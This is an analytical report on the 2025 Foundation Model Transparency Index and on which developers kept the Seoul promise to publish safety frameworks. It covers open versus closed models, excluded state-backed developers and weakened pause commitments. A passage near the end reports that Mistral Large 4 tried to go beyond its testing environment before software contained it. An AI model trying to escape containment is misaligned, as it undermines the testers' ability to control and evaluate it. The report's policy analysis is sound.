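Open release best explains the technical half of the pattern. All five companies with open flagship models earned at least 75% on model information. Among the eight with closed flagships, only Writer did, and six earned nothing. People who download a model need to know its size and structure, and they could work out some of these details from the files anyway, so an open developer loses little by publishing them.

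Publishing technical details may also bring a commercial benefit. Fortune (2026) reports that downloads and the number of new models built on an existing one have become a measure of influence in the competition between American and Chinese AI companies, so Alibaba gains from technical documents that make Qwen easier to adapt. For DeepSeek, low cost was part of the appeal, and its paper on V3 presented the number of processor hours as an achievement. A company that spends heavily on computing power and sees it as a competitive advantage has more reason to keep the figure private. Wan and colleagues note that developers of the models thought to have used the most computation disclose the least about it.

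Open release explains less of the missing safety information. A developer cannot see how people use models on their own computers, so some usage figures may not exist. But the researchers give companies credit for explaining what they do not know, as IBM did about its customers' use of its models. IBM and AI21 Labs, both open developers, earned 100% and 71% on monitoring. Companies that release open weights can still publish risk tests or an address for reporting flaws.

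Fear of American lawsuits does not seem to be the main reason companies disclose little about their training data. Lawsuits do give them a reason to keep their sources private, and Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. But Chinese companies are probably less exposed to American litigation, and they still earned only two of the 12 points for acquiring data, between OpenAI's one and Anthropic's three. Wan and colleagues also suggest that publishing risks could expose a company to lawsuits from customers whom those risks later harm. That should discourage Anthropic and OpenAI at least as much as DeepSeek, yet both publish more about risks than DeepSeek does.

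Domestic rules could matter in ways the Index cannot detect. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions may reflect American or Western ideas of oversight, and that Chinese companies may have other ways of working with their government. A company could report its safety tests to a Chinese regulator and publish none of them. This might explain the zero on cooperation with government bodies, but it seems less likely to explain the lack of a public way to report flaws. xAI, which operates under American law, also has zeros on risks and monitoring.

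The effort a company put into the Index affects its scores more on some topics than on others. On 59% of the indicators about inputs, only companies that had written their own reports earned a point, compared with 17% of those about the model and 22% of those about use and impact. Alibaba and DeepSeek probably lost points on data and energy because they didn't write their own reports. That is less likely to explain their zeros on monitoring, where the researchers could find more of the answers in public documents. Anthropic didn't write its own report either, but it earned four of the seven points for monitoring, although its staff worked extensively with the researchers on the draft.

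Wan and colleagues also looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as model weights or terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points on these, and the rest averaged 3.5. The researchers should have been able to find everything for these indicators, so the companies that declined to write a report seem to publish somewhat less in general.

Wan and colleagues found scores from near zero to 100% on most topics and conclude that much depends on the priority each company gives to transparency. This explanation fits the safety results better than any single outside pressure does. Anthropic and OpenAI publish risk evaluations, and DeepSeek and Alibaba could have done the same without losing any benefit of open release.

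### What have newer models disclosed?

Alibaba's more recent releases test the link between open weights and technical disclosure. The company has kept the weights of its top models closed since late 2025, including those of *Qwen3.7-Max*, its preferred model for text tasks such as coding. According to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, Alibaba did not disclose the model's parameter count, architecture, training data or training methods.

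Alibaba published the size and architecture of Qwen 3. If the researchers judged Qwen3.7-Max as its flagship under the 2025 rules, the company would lose at least three of its 26 points, the ones for open weights, basic properties and detailed architecture. It would probably also lose the point for the amount of training data. The same Chinese company made both models, so the technical openness of Qwen 3 seems to have depended on the decision to release its weights. Mistral's record also suggests this, since it lost all 15 of its points on inputs when it switched to a closed flagship.

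Open models still tend to lack a full account of their data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the training data information that the Open Source Initiative requires for an AI model. The Initiative maintains a widely used definition of open source, and the Index draws on it for its indicator on whether outsiders could reproduce the training data. In 2025, IBM earned the point for that indicator and DeepSeek did not.

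## Which state-backed developers does the Index leave out, and how would they score?

The 2025 Index leaves out both Abu Dhabi developers with documented state ties. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which belongs to the Abu Dhabi government, is missing because it is not a company. G42 is a company partly owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund, but the researchers seem never to have contacted it. They contacted Zhipu, the Chinese developer reputedly part-owned by state funds, but received no reply.

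### How a developer drops out

Wan and colleagues considered only companies that had released a foundation model in 2025, which ruled out non-profit and academic developers. Among these, they looked for prominent models and a mix of company types, kinds of model and regions, but they did not try to vary ownership.

The condition about companies excludes every developer run by a public body. TII is the clearest case, and Shanghai AI Laboratory is another if its reputation as a government-backed institute is accurate. Switzerland's Apertus project also fails the condition. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) lists its main affiliations as EPFL and ETH Zurich, which are public universities, and CSCS, the Swiss national supercomputing centre. The other contributors come from universities and research institutes, apart from two advisers at Vischer, a law firm.

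The 2025 edition would have left out Apertus whatever its rule about ownership, because the researchers scored each company's flagship model as of May 2025 and the Apertus report dates from September. A later edition could include Apertus only if the researchers dropped the requirement that developers be companies.

| Developer | Tie to a state | Why it has no score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TII (Abu Dhabi) | Run by a public body | Not a company |
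| Apertus project (Switzerland) | Run by public bodies | Not a company, and its report came out after May 2025 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (China) | Run by a public body (provisional) | Not a company |
| G42 (Abu Dhabi) | Part-owned by a state fund | The researchers probably did not contact it |
| Naver (South Korea) | Private, linked to a national programme (provisional) | The researchers probably did not contact it |
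| Zhipu (China) | Part-owned by state funds (provisional) | Did not reply to the researchers |

The researchers contacted 23 companies, up from 19 the year before, and ten of the 23 have no score. Zhipu and Stability AI did not respond. 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined.

That makes nine names, but Wan and colleagues count ten non-participants. The unnamed company could be G42 or Naver, but not both. At least one of them, and probably both, must be absent because the researchers chose not to contact it, rather than because of anything the company did.

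Wan and colleagues report the reasons companies gave for declining, but do not name the companies. One said it did not regard itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third argued that this type of transparency does not suit companies that sell to businesses. That argument is hard to reconcile with the results, because the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses.

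Zhipu's failure to write a report is very weak evidence about the effect of state ownership. With outside help, the researchers contacted at least five Chinese companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu, 01.AI and Baidu). None of the five wrote a report, while six of the thirteen American companies they contacted did. Whatever kept all five from taking part is therefore a more likely explanation for Zhipu's missing report than its state shareholders.

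Even if Zhipu and G42 had both replied, the researchers would probably have had too few companies to compare state-backed developers with the rest. They wanted at least four companies in each group for their regional comparison, so they compared American companies with all others instead of with Chinese ones. Excluding public institutes, G42 and Zhipu are the only developers in the table that a state may partly own. Mistral, which the Index does score, would be a third if a French public bank owns shares in it. To report an average for state-backed developers, the Index would need to include more part-owned companies or change its rule about public institutes.

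### Should the Index exclude public institutions?

Wan and colleagues give one reason for leaving out developers that are not companies: "their practices naturally differ from profit-seeking companies". They applied the same exclusion in earlier editions. It covers private charities and universities as well as state institutes, so there is no sign that they meant to spare governments from scrutiny.

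There is a reasonable case for the exclusion, because several indicators are designed for businesses with customers. A developer can earn points for disclosing its main products' monthly user numbers, the split between consumer and business use, which large companies use its model, and what extra protections business customers receive. A university that releases a model but sells nothing might lose these points without hiding anything.

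The opposite distortion is also possible, because university researchers routinely publish their methods, and a project that releases its data and code could score very highly on inputs. If it took first place, companies could reply that it had no competitors and no trade secrets to protect. Wan and colleagues also want the Index to change how companies behave, and a ranking puts more pressure on a company with investors and business customers than on a public institute.

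Still, these objections apply to a minority of the questions. A public institute has to obtain and process training data and pay for computing power, as a company does, so all 34 indicators on inputs make sense for it. The questions about a model's size, risks and safeguards also make sense.

The scoring rules also allow for many of the questions that don't suit some developers. One indicator covers free credits that let outside researchers use a model through the developer's servers. According to Stanford CRFM, a developer can earn that point by disclosing that it gives no credits. A developer whose model does not derive from any other can likewise earn the model dependencies point by saying so. A university could answer some of the commercial questions in the same way, although not every indicator allows this.

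Wan and colleagues rank different kinds of company together. They score Midjourney, which makes images for consumers, and IBM, which sells language models to businesses, on the same 100 questions. To account for such differences, they publish separate averages for different kinds of company. They could do the same for public institutions, or publish the institutions' scores without ranking them.

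Including public institutions would also help explain why companies disclose so little. Google and Anthropic defend some of their refusals on commercial grounds, which apply much less to a university. If public institutes published their computing power and data sources while companies with similar models did not, commercial secrecy would look like a better explanation. If the institutes disclosed just as little, the cause would have to be something else, such as legal risk, security or the work of keeping records. TII, as a state institute, may have strategic secrets of its own, so a Swiss university would make a clearer comparison.

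Public funding is another reason to include public institutions. IBM told the researchers that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing. For a private company, that figure mainly interests investors and competitors, but for a public project it would be government spending. Leaving public institutions out of the ranking is fairly defensible, but not scoring them at all seems hard to justify.

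### A missing score is not a zero

A score of zero would mean that the researchers had looked for 100 kinds of information and found that the developer disclosed none of them adequately. The lowest score in 2025 was 14, and the lowest in any edition was Amazon's 12 in 2023.

A true zero is also unlikely, because any organisation that offers a public model under normal terms would probably earn a few points. All thirteen companies in the 2025 Index earned the points for terms of use, a model change log, a description of who may use the model, and a list of permitted and forbidden uses. Developers publish most of this material for ordinary legal and practical reasons.

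Treating missing scores as zeros would badly distort the average. The thirteen published scores add up to 529, for an official average of 40.69. Adding zeros for the ten companies that did not take part would lower the average to 23, even though nobody had examined any of their documents.

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged about 54 points and the other six averaged 25, partly because companies that decline to write one seem to publish less in general. A below-average score is a reasonable guess for a company if all one knows is that it declined.

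However, it is a poor guess at what any particular company, such as Zhipu or Microsoft, would have scored, because scores varied widely among companies that did not write a report. Anthropic scored 46, above OpenAI, Google and Amazon, which did write reports, while xAI scored 14.

Refusal also affected companies differently. Microsoft declined and stayed out of the ranking because the researchers did not compile a report on it. They did compile reports on Anthropic and xAI because both were at the technical frontier, and xAI, which had also declined, tied for last place.

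This gives a company that expects a low score a reason to refuse, unless the researchers consider it important enough to score anyway. The published average may therefore be somewhat too high. It could also be too low, since some absent companies might have had useful things to disclose. AI21 Labs scored 25 in 2023, when the researchers compiled its report, and 66 in 2025, when it wrote its own, though the questions and the model had also changed.

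Nobody asked TII or Apertus for a report, so they didn't refuse one, and their absence from the Index isn't evidence of how open they are.

### Twelve indicators as an illustration

The Index's criteria are public, so anyone can apply them to a developer the researchers left out. The example below applies twelve indicators, four from each of the Index's three groups, to Apertus and TII's flagship Falcon model. It is an illustration, not an official rating.

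In the table, all twelve of DeepSeek's marks and nine of OpenAI's are official. OpenAI's other three, marked "probably", are inferences from its totals on each topic. The entries for Apertus and Falcon are only estimates, based on the two projects' general reputation and on how the researchers scored companies that release open weights. A scorer working through the projects' own documents could overturn any of these estimates.

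| Indicator | Companies that earned it (of 13) | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Apertus (estimate) | Falcon (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data size | 5 | No | Yes | Probably yes | Probably yes |
| External data access | 1 or 2 | No | No | Probably yes | Probably no |
| Computation in the final training run | 2 | No | No | Probably yes | Probably no |
| Energy used in the final training run | 2 | No | No | Probably yes | Probably no |
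| Basic model properties | 6 | No | Yes | Probably yes | Probably yes |
| Train-test overlap | 0 | No | No | Probably no | Probably no |
| Risk evaluation | 4 | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Risk thresholds | 7 | Probably yes | No | Probably no | Probably no |
| Amount of usage | At least 1 | No | No | Probably no | Probably no |
| Government use | Unclear | Probably no | No | Probably no | Probably no |
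| Misuse incident reporting | At least 1 | Probably yes | No | Probably no | Probably no |
| Permitted and prohibited users | 13 | Yes | Yes | Probably yes | Probably yes |

DeepSeek earns three of the twelve points. OpenAI earns between two and five, probably four. Apertus would earn about six and Falcon about three.

### The marks on inputs

To earn the point for data size, a developer must report how much data it used to train the model, accurate to one significant figure and broken down by type, such as text or images. Four of the five companies with open flagship models earned it. Apertus has a reputation for releasing its data and code as well as its weights, so it very likely reports the amount. The estimate for Falcon is less certain because it is based on those five companies' results.

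The point for external data access is much harder to earn. The developer must name at least one organisation that can use the training data directly and is financially independent of the developer. IBM earned it, and Writer may have too.

When a state-backed developer shares data with another public institution, it may be unclear whether the recipient is independent. If TII gave its data to another organisation under the same government council, that organisation would hardly be independent. Giving another Swiss public university access to Apertus's data might raise the same doubt. A developer that lets anyone download its data avoids the problem, because private companies and foreign researchers can then obtain it too. Apertus would probably qualify on that basis, though a strict scorer might still want a named outside user.

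To earn the point for computation, a developer must give the total number of operations and explain how it measured or estimated that total. DeepSeek gave processor hours for V3 but no total. Its 2.8 million hours are roughly 10 billion seconds, so the total would be 3 × 10²⁴ operations if each processor averaged 300 trillion a second, and 4 × 10²⁴ if each averaged 400 trillion. The criterion calls for accuracy to one significant figure, and the assumed speed can change that figure, so an outsider's estimate is a poor substitute for the developer's own.

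A developer can avoid this difficulty by publishing its own compute estimate, which it can then use to estimate energy with little extra work. Stanford CRFM's sample answer starts from 5 × 10²⁵ operations and applies a standard conversion factor for the processors to get about 10,000 megawatt-hours. The link between the two estimates probably helps explain why the same two companies, IBM and Writer, earned both points.

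Meta did not earn the point for energy use, though it published enough to estimate the figure. It reported 7.38 million processor hours and a power rating of 700 watts per processor, which multiply to about 5,200 megawatt-hours before cooling and other overheads. It also published its carbon emissions from training. Wan and colleagues credit only IBM and Writer with disclosing energy use, so a developer apparently has to state the total itself.

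The Apertus team is well placed to state both totals because it includes people from CSCS, the supercomputing centre that runs the machines. A company that rents processors, by contrast, may have to ask its provider for energy data. The team's position does not prove that it disclosed the totals. These two entries are the least certain of the six positive ones for Apertus, which would have only four without them.

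The estimate assumes Falcon would earn no points for disclosing computation and energy, because IBM was the only one of the five open companies to earn either. If TII did publish its own figures for both, its total would rise from three to five.

### The marks on the model

Basic model properties is the point both projects are most likely to earn. A developer must disclose all five of the model's input types, output types, size, components and architecture. DeepSeek did so for R1, including its 671 billion parameters. All five companies with open flagship models earned this point. OpenAI disclosed too little about o3 to earn it.

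No company earned the point for train-test overlap. To earn it, a developer must report how much of each test also appears in its training data, for every capability test whose results it publishes, and explain its method. A developer that checks only its most important tests doesn't get the point. Stanford CRFM's sample answer lists overlaps of 1.6% to 9% for four tests.

This criterion can be harsh on open projects. If Apertus lets outsiders search its training data, they can measure the overlap with each test, which they can't do for o3. Apertus would still score zero unless its own team measured and published those overlaps. The researchers have a reason for the rule, since most readers will never run such a search, but a zero for Apertus would mean something different from OpenAI's zero.

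The estimates for risk evaluation are the most doubtful in the table. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned this point. They include two of the five open companies, too even a split to help predict how Apertus or Falcon would score. Timing could also decide the score, since a safety test published months after release would not meet the definition.

Both projects would probably lose a point on risk thresholds. TII has not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, and the institutions behind Apertus never promised one. They could have set thresholds voluntarily, and a short passage in a technical report might be enough, because the Index's definition includes a level of risk that triggers extra checks.

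It is fairly safe to infer that OpenAI earned the point on thresholds. Seven companies earned it. Wan and colleagues name five that did not, and IBM must have earned it because it scored 100% on release. That leaves seven companies, including OpenAI, of which six earned the point and one missed it. OpenAI is unlikely to be the one that missed it because it has a Preparedness Framework.

### The marks on use

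A developer that cannot track all use of its model can still earn the point for amount of usage. Writer earned all five points for usage data, even though Wan and colleagues found that no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. They also report that Writer and IBM explained which information they lacked from the businesses that deploy their models, which is presumably how Writer earned the amount-of-usage point.

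Apertus and TII could probably do the same in a sentence or two. The table gives them a "probably no" because a developer has little reason to do so unless asked. OpenAI's mark is certain because Wan and colleagues show that its single point for usage data was for its policy on keeping and deleting user data.

The indicator on government use covers the five largest government contracts for use of the model. It works poorly for state-backed developers, whose government use readers would most like to know about. A ministry in Abu Dhabi could download Falcon without a contract, or get help from TII because both belong to the same government. TII could then accurately report that it had no contracts, which would hide most of the relationship. A better question for a public institute would be which public bodies use the model and for what.

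OpenAI probably missed this point too, because it earned only one of the seven points for impact, and that one could have come from any of the other six indicators. Its score on misuse reporting is harder to infer. OpenAI earned five of the seven points for monitoring, one of them for its bug bounty. The other four came from six indicators, including the one on misuse incidents, so OpenAI more likely than not earned that point.

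Apertus and Falcon have negative entries on misuse because the indicator takes a lot of work to satisfy. A developer must disclose misuse incidents involving its model, but it may not learn about misuse of copies that run on other people's computers. A developer can still earn the point with an open model, as IBM did.

The point for permitted and prohibited users should be easy, since every company earned it. The indicator covers the developer's main distribution channels, so a public project that distributes its model through outside websites would need terms that apply there too. A software licence alone, without a description of who may use the model, might not be enough.

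### How much the example can show

Apertus scores higher than both OpenAI and DeepSeek in this exercise, almost entirely because of the four indicators on inputs. Without those, it would earn two of the remaining eight points, the same as DeepSeek, while OpenAI would probably earn four. If the estimates are right, the Swiss project has the strengths of other open developers to a greater degree, but shares their usual weakness on safety and use.

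Most of the estimates for Falcon are based on the record of private companies with open models, so its resemblance to DeepSeek was inevitable and is not a finding. Only a full reading of TII's documents could show whether a government institute publishes more or less than a private company.

Comparing Apertus with IBM helps test claims about public ownership. IBM's official results imply that it earned between nine and eleven of these twelve points, and train-test overlap is the only one it certainly missed. A private company with an open model can therefore match or exceed the seven points that Apertus would earn on the most generous estimate.

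The sample is also too small to rank developers that are close together. DeepSeek earns 25% of the points here, compared with 32% in the full Index. For a developer with a score of 32, a random sample of twelve indicators would typically be off by about 13 percentage points, or one and a half indicators. These twelve were not chosen at random, and they include one that no developer earned. The one-point gap between OpenAI and DeepSeek therefore doesn't show which is more transparent, and even Apertus's larger lead depends on two uncertain entries.

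Both public projects could raise their total scores with little effort if someone sent them the questionnaire. They could explain what they cannot know about how people use downloaded copies, and report total energy use and computation instead of leaving readers to calculate them. Publishing risk thresholds would take more effort, because each developer would first have to decide which results would stop a release.

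## Who kept the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework?

Twelve of the twenty developers that have signed the Seoul commitments have published a safety framework. Nine are American, and the other three are Cohere, Naver and G42. An Abu Dhabi state fund owns part of G42. TII, which the Abu Dhabi government runs, had not published a framework by December 2025, and neither Zhipu nor Mistral had by June 2026.

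### What did the signatories promise?

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalties. AGORA's copy of the text has eight numbered paragraphs on risk management, accountability and transparency.

Signatories promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also had to explain how they chose their thresholds for intolerable risk and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. According to a note at the end of the commitments, it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached a threshold, so a phrase such as "unacceptable danger" is not enough.

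A company whose model reaches a threshold can keep developing or deploying it only if the company judges that its safeguards will keep the remaining risk below the threshold. For example, if a company sets the threshold at the ability to break into a power company's network without human help, and its newest model can do that, it must add safeguards and judge whether they are enough. If no safeguards are enough, it must not develop or deploy the model.

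The signatories agreed to take advice on their thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate. They also agreed to explain what role, if any, outsiders play in checking compliance with the signatories' frameworks.

Signatories were to demonstrate all this by publishing a framework. This was the only promise with a deadline, the Paris summit that opened on 10 February 2025. It is also the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a document exists. Signatories separately promised to report publicly what their models can and cannot do, which is much of what a model card contains, but METR's list does not cover those reports.

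The text gives signatories some flexibility. It applies only to "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. Signatories can also change their approach if they publicly explain why.

The UK government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), quotes three developers with documented or reputed state ties. Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, called it imperative to develop robust safety measures. Najwa Aaraj, TII's chief executive, said safety had to stay at the core of the technology. Kiril Evtimov of G42 said the company was committing to "rigorous safety frameworks and transparent governance". Of the three, only G42 is known to have published a framework.

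### Which of the twenty have published?

Most entries in the table come from METR's list as of December 2025. Evidence that the Future of Life Institute collected until 3 June 2026 updates the entries for seven companies. State ties marked "provisional" are based on general reputation.

| Signatory | Home and any tie to a state | Signed | Published framework | Latest evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
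| Amazon | United States | May 2024 | Frontier Model Safety Framework | December 2025 |
| Anthropic | United States | May 2024 | Responsible Scaling Policy | June 2026 |
| Google | United States | May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework | June 2026 |
| IBM | United States | May 2024 | None for severe risks | December 2025 |
| Inflection AI | United States | May 2024 | None | December 2025 |
| Magic | United States | February 2025 | AGI Readiness Policy | December 2025 |
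| Meta | United States | May 2024 | Frontier AI Framework, later Advanced AI Scaling Framework | June 2026 |
| Microsoft | United States | May 2024 | Frontier Governance Framework | December 2025 |
| Nvidia | United States | February 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | December 2025 |
| OpenAI | United States | May 2024 | Preparedness Framework | June 2026 |
| xAI | United States | May 2024 | Risk Management Framework | June 2026 |
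| Cohere | Canada | May 2024 | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | December 2025 |
| G42 | Abu Dhabi, part-owned by a state fund | May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | December 2025 |
| Naver | South Korea, private but linked to a national programme (provisional) | May 2024 | AI Safety Framework | December 2025 |
| Mistral | France, private but linked to a national programme (provisional) | May 2024 | None | June 2026 |
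| Samsung | South Korea | May 2024 | Only a framework for AI on its devices | December 2025 |
| TII | Abu Dhabi, run by the government | May 2024 | None | December 2025 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China, part-owned by state funds (provisional) | May 2024 | None | June 2026 |
| MiniMax | China | February 2025 | None | December 2025 |
| 01.AI | China | February 2025 | None | December 2025 |

The four late signatories had very little time to publish a framework. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, reported their names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. Nvidia probably published its framework a little late, since an early copy of METR's list includes xAI's draft framework but none from Nvidia.

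Progress then stopped. METR (2025) counted twelve publishers in March 2025, and its count in December named the same twelve.

### Are there six defaulters or eight?

Twelve of the twenty signatories published a framework. Of the other eight, METR lists six as having "not yet published" one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, TII and Zhipu. It describes the other two, IBM and Samsung, separately because each published something related. IBM summarised its existing rules for governing AI, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

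Eight is the better count of broken promises. The signatories agreed to publish a framework "focused on severe risks", and METR states that IBM's summary is not such a framework. Samsung's case is less clear, because a framework for AI on devices could in principle cover severe risks. But METR doesn't include Samsung among the twelve, and models that run on a phone are rarely the most advanced.

All the signatories promised to publish a framework. IBM and Samsung could argue that most of the commitments do not apply to them because they do not make frontier models, and TII could say the same about Falcon. This is a fair reason to worry less about their missing frameworks than we would about a missing framework at OpenAI. But a developer without a frontier model could still have met the deadline by stating this in a short document and explaining what it would do if that changed.

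### Do state-backed signatories do worse?

Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries. If the twelve signatories to publish were picked at random from the twenty, nine or more would be American about 4% of the time. The gap is probably not just luck, although the signatories differ in many ways besides nationality.

Some American labs had a head start. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework the same year, so neither had to write a framework from scratch. Without these two, the American figure falls to seven of nine, still more than twice the figure for the rest.

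Outside the United States, ties to a state seem to make little difference:

| Signatories outside the United States | Published | Did not publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run or part-owned by a state (Zhipu provisional) | G42 | TII, Zhipu |
| Private, linked to a national programme (provisional) | Naver | Mistral |
| Private, no known tie | Cohere | Samsung, MiniMax, 01.AI |

Exactly one developer in each group published a safety framework. The groups are far too small to rule out an effect of state ownership, but the results don't support the idea that state-backed developers are especially likely to break this promise.

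In China's case, nationality fits the results better than state backing does. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework when METR or the Future of Life Institute last checked. MLex describes MiniMax as backed by Alibaba and Tencent, and 01.AI as the creation of Kai-Fu Lee, a former executive at Google and Microsoft. Zhipu has state shareholders, but its backers also include Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. Whatever kept MiniMax and 01.AI from publishing could have affected Zhipu too, so its missing framework need not be due to its state shareholders.

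As for the two Abu Dhabi signatories, SaferAI's help with G42's framework may explain the different results better than ownership does.

### Have Mistral and Zhipu caught up?

The deadline was a summit in France, Mistral's home country, but sixteen months later the Future of Life Institute found no framework from the company. The institute ranked Mistral last in July 2026. According to AFP's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, Mistral objected that the ranking method penalises open-weight models, because the businesses that download them decide how to deploy them and can build the safety controls they need. It also said it complies with the EU's AI Act.

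Mistral is right that it cannot enforce safeguards on a copy that runs on someone else's computer, but this does not explain why it has no framework. A developer can decide before release which abilities would make a model too dangerous to give away. That decision matters more for open weights because nobody can recall them. Meta published its framework while its leading models were open.

European rules could also make a public framework easier to write. Mistral signed the EU Code of Practice, and in a passage quoted by METR, the Code's signatories agree to define measurable levels of risk. Mistral may therefore have written thresholds that only regulators can see. If so, it could publish them with little extra work, but private thresholds would not fulfil the Seoul promise.

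Mistral has described some testing of its newest model, Mistral Large 4. It announced the model in October 2026 and planned to release the weights on the 27th, according to Reuters' *France's Mistral announces new AI model*. Before then, some cybersecurity experts and state authorities could test a version with fewer safety barriers. Pierre Stock, a vice president at Mistral, told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment but software had contained it.

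The Seoul text encourages companies to use outside tests of this kind. But without a published threshold, readers cannot tell whether any result would have led Mistral to delay or cancel the release. The model tried to leave its test environment, and readers do not know whether Mistral had decided beforehand how serious that would be.

In November 2026, Mistral joined Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and three other companies in a new international appeal on AI security. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), developers promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties, so the new promise will be harder to track than the one Mistral made in Seoul.

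Zhipu had no published framework by June 2026 either, but it has been more willing than Mistral to discuss severe risks. It answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, while Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. Zhipu's Peng Zhang also signed an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. No leader of the other eight companies in the institute's index had signed.

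Zhipu may therefore have skipped the framework because it prefers to wait for the Chinese government to set the rules, and seems unlikely to have done so because it dismisses severe risks. The institute criticises all three Chinese companies in its index for deferring to government guidance on the most extreme risks, and advises each to publish a framework of its own.

### How did the Midas Project grade the signatories?

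The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker applies a stricter test than METR's list, which carries a warning that listing a framework is not an endorsement. The Midas Project checked whether each of the sixteen original signatories had publicly fulfilled every part of the promise.

Ten of the sixteen companies failed to fulfil every part of the Seoul promise, according to the project's press release of 19 February 2025 in the Journal of Cyber Policy. Six companies received an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-.

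The six F grades probably went to IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, TII and Zhipu, the six original signatories that METR does not credit with a framework. If so, the Midas Project treated IBM and Samsung as having broken the promise, and four other companies, including Meta and xAI, published something but still fell short. xAI had released only a draft at the time, which METR accepted as a publication.

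The tracker advised readers not to take its grades too seriously. It described them as one opinionated view of how good the policies were on paper and, where there was evidence, how well companies had carried them out. The warning is sensible because a single letter cannot show whether a company lost marks for weak wording or poor follow-through. The verdict that ten companies fell short is more useful than the difference between, say, a C and a D.

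The author was also troubled by the conditions that companies had attached to their promises. Google wrote that it might not adopt the measures in its framework unless other developers adopted similar ones. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The signatories had not agreed to any such exceptions in Seoul.

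The author planned to update the tracker as policies changed, but it is unclear whether the updates have continued. The published counts are as of February 2025. xAI has since replaced its draft and Meta has issued a fuller framework, so their grades may be out of date.

METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks is a more recent check on whether they contain what the signatories promised. Of the versions METR examined in December 2025, nine had thresholds for dangerous abilities, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 had all three.

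By this measure, fewer than a third of the twenty signatories had published the central parts of what they promised. Of those that had, G42 was the only one from outside the United States and the only one with a known state tie. A framework can have these parts and still be weak. Stelling and colleagues gave half of the twelve frameworks scores of about 18% or less.

### What happens when a company weakens its framework?

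A developer that publishes a strong promise and later weakens it still counts as having published a framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest example. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of it since September 2023. METR's December 2025 comparison used version 2.2, which had conditions for halting both development and deployment.

Anthropic replaced that version with 3.0 in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute calls the change a "walk-back" and advises Anthropic to reverse it. The policy had reached version 3.4 by METR's latest listing.

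The institute found the same tendency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. All four companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and some had made a pause depend on what competitors do. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

It is debatable whether such a change breaks the Seoul commitments. The signatories agreed that their approaches might evolve, and a company that publishes a new version with its reasons has followed that part of the text. But they also agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds, with no exception for a company that is behind its rivals. A company that would go ahead with such a model because it is behind may have kept its promise to publish a framework but given up the most important promise the framework was supposed to contain.

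There is a serious argument for the exception. If one careful company stops while less careful ones continue, the most dangerous models may still appear, and the careful company will have less influence over them. But the signatories were already competing with each other in May 2024 and could have raised this problem then. They promised restraint anyway. Because the leading companies are close together, a promise that lapses whenever a rival is close will rarely apply.

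The same companies now speak more favourably of a joint pause. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The institute points out that all these statements depend on several companies, including some in the United States and China, stopping together on terms they can verify. The Seoul promise, by contrast, required each company to act alone on its own model.

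The institute's record of the Seoul commitments lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as "substantially implemented", meaning that most of the measures they describe are in operation. Anthropic's entry relies on what the company reported in a survey. This status does not conflict with the finding that Anthropic weakened its pause promise, because a company can fully carry out a weaker policy.

METR's December 2025 list shows no updates to G42's or Naver's frameworks. The two companies had therefore not visibly weakened their promises by then, but they also had not revised them in response to more capable models, even though the signatories agreed to keep improving their methods.

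Publishing a framework is also less voluntary for American labs than it used to be. METR quotes a California law, Senate Bill 53, that requires large developers of frontier models to write a framework, follow it and publish it prominently on their websites. The nine American signatories that have frameworks had all published them by March 2025, so the law does not explain the gap with other countries. But a new version from one of these labs is now weaker evidence that the lab takes its Seoul promise seriously.

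### Which frameworks lie outside the Seoul list?

Most Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, did not sign the Seoul commitments. In December 2024 a group of Chinese companies adopted their own AI Safety Commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found strikingly similar to the Seoul text. The companies promised to test their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and build organisations that keep advanced systems secure.

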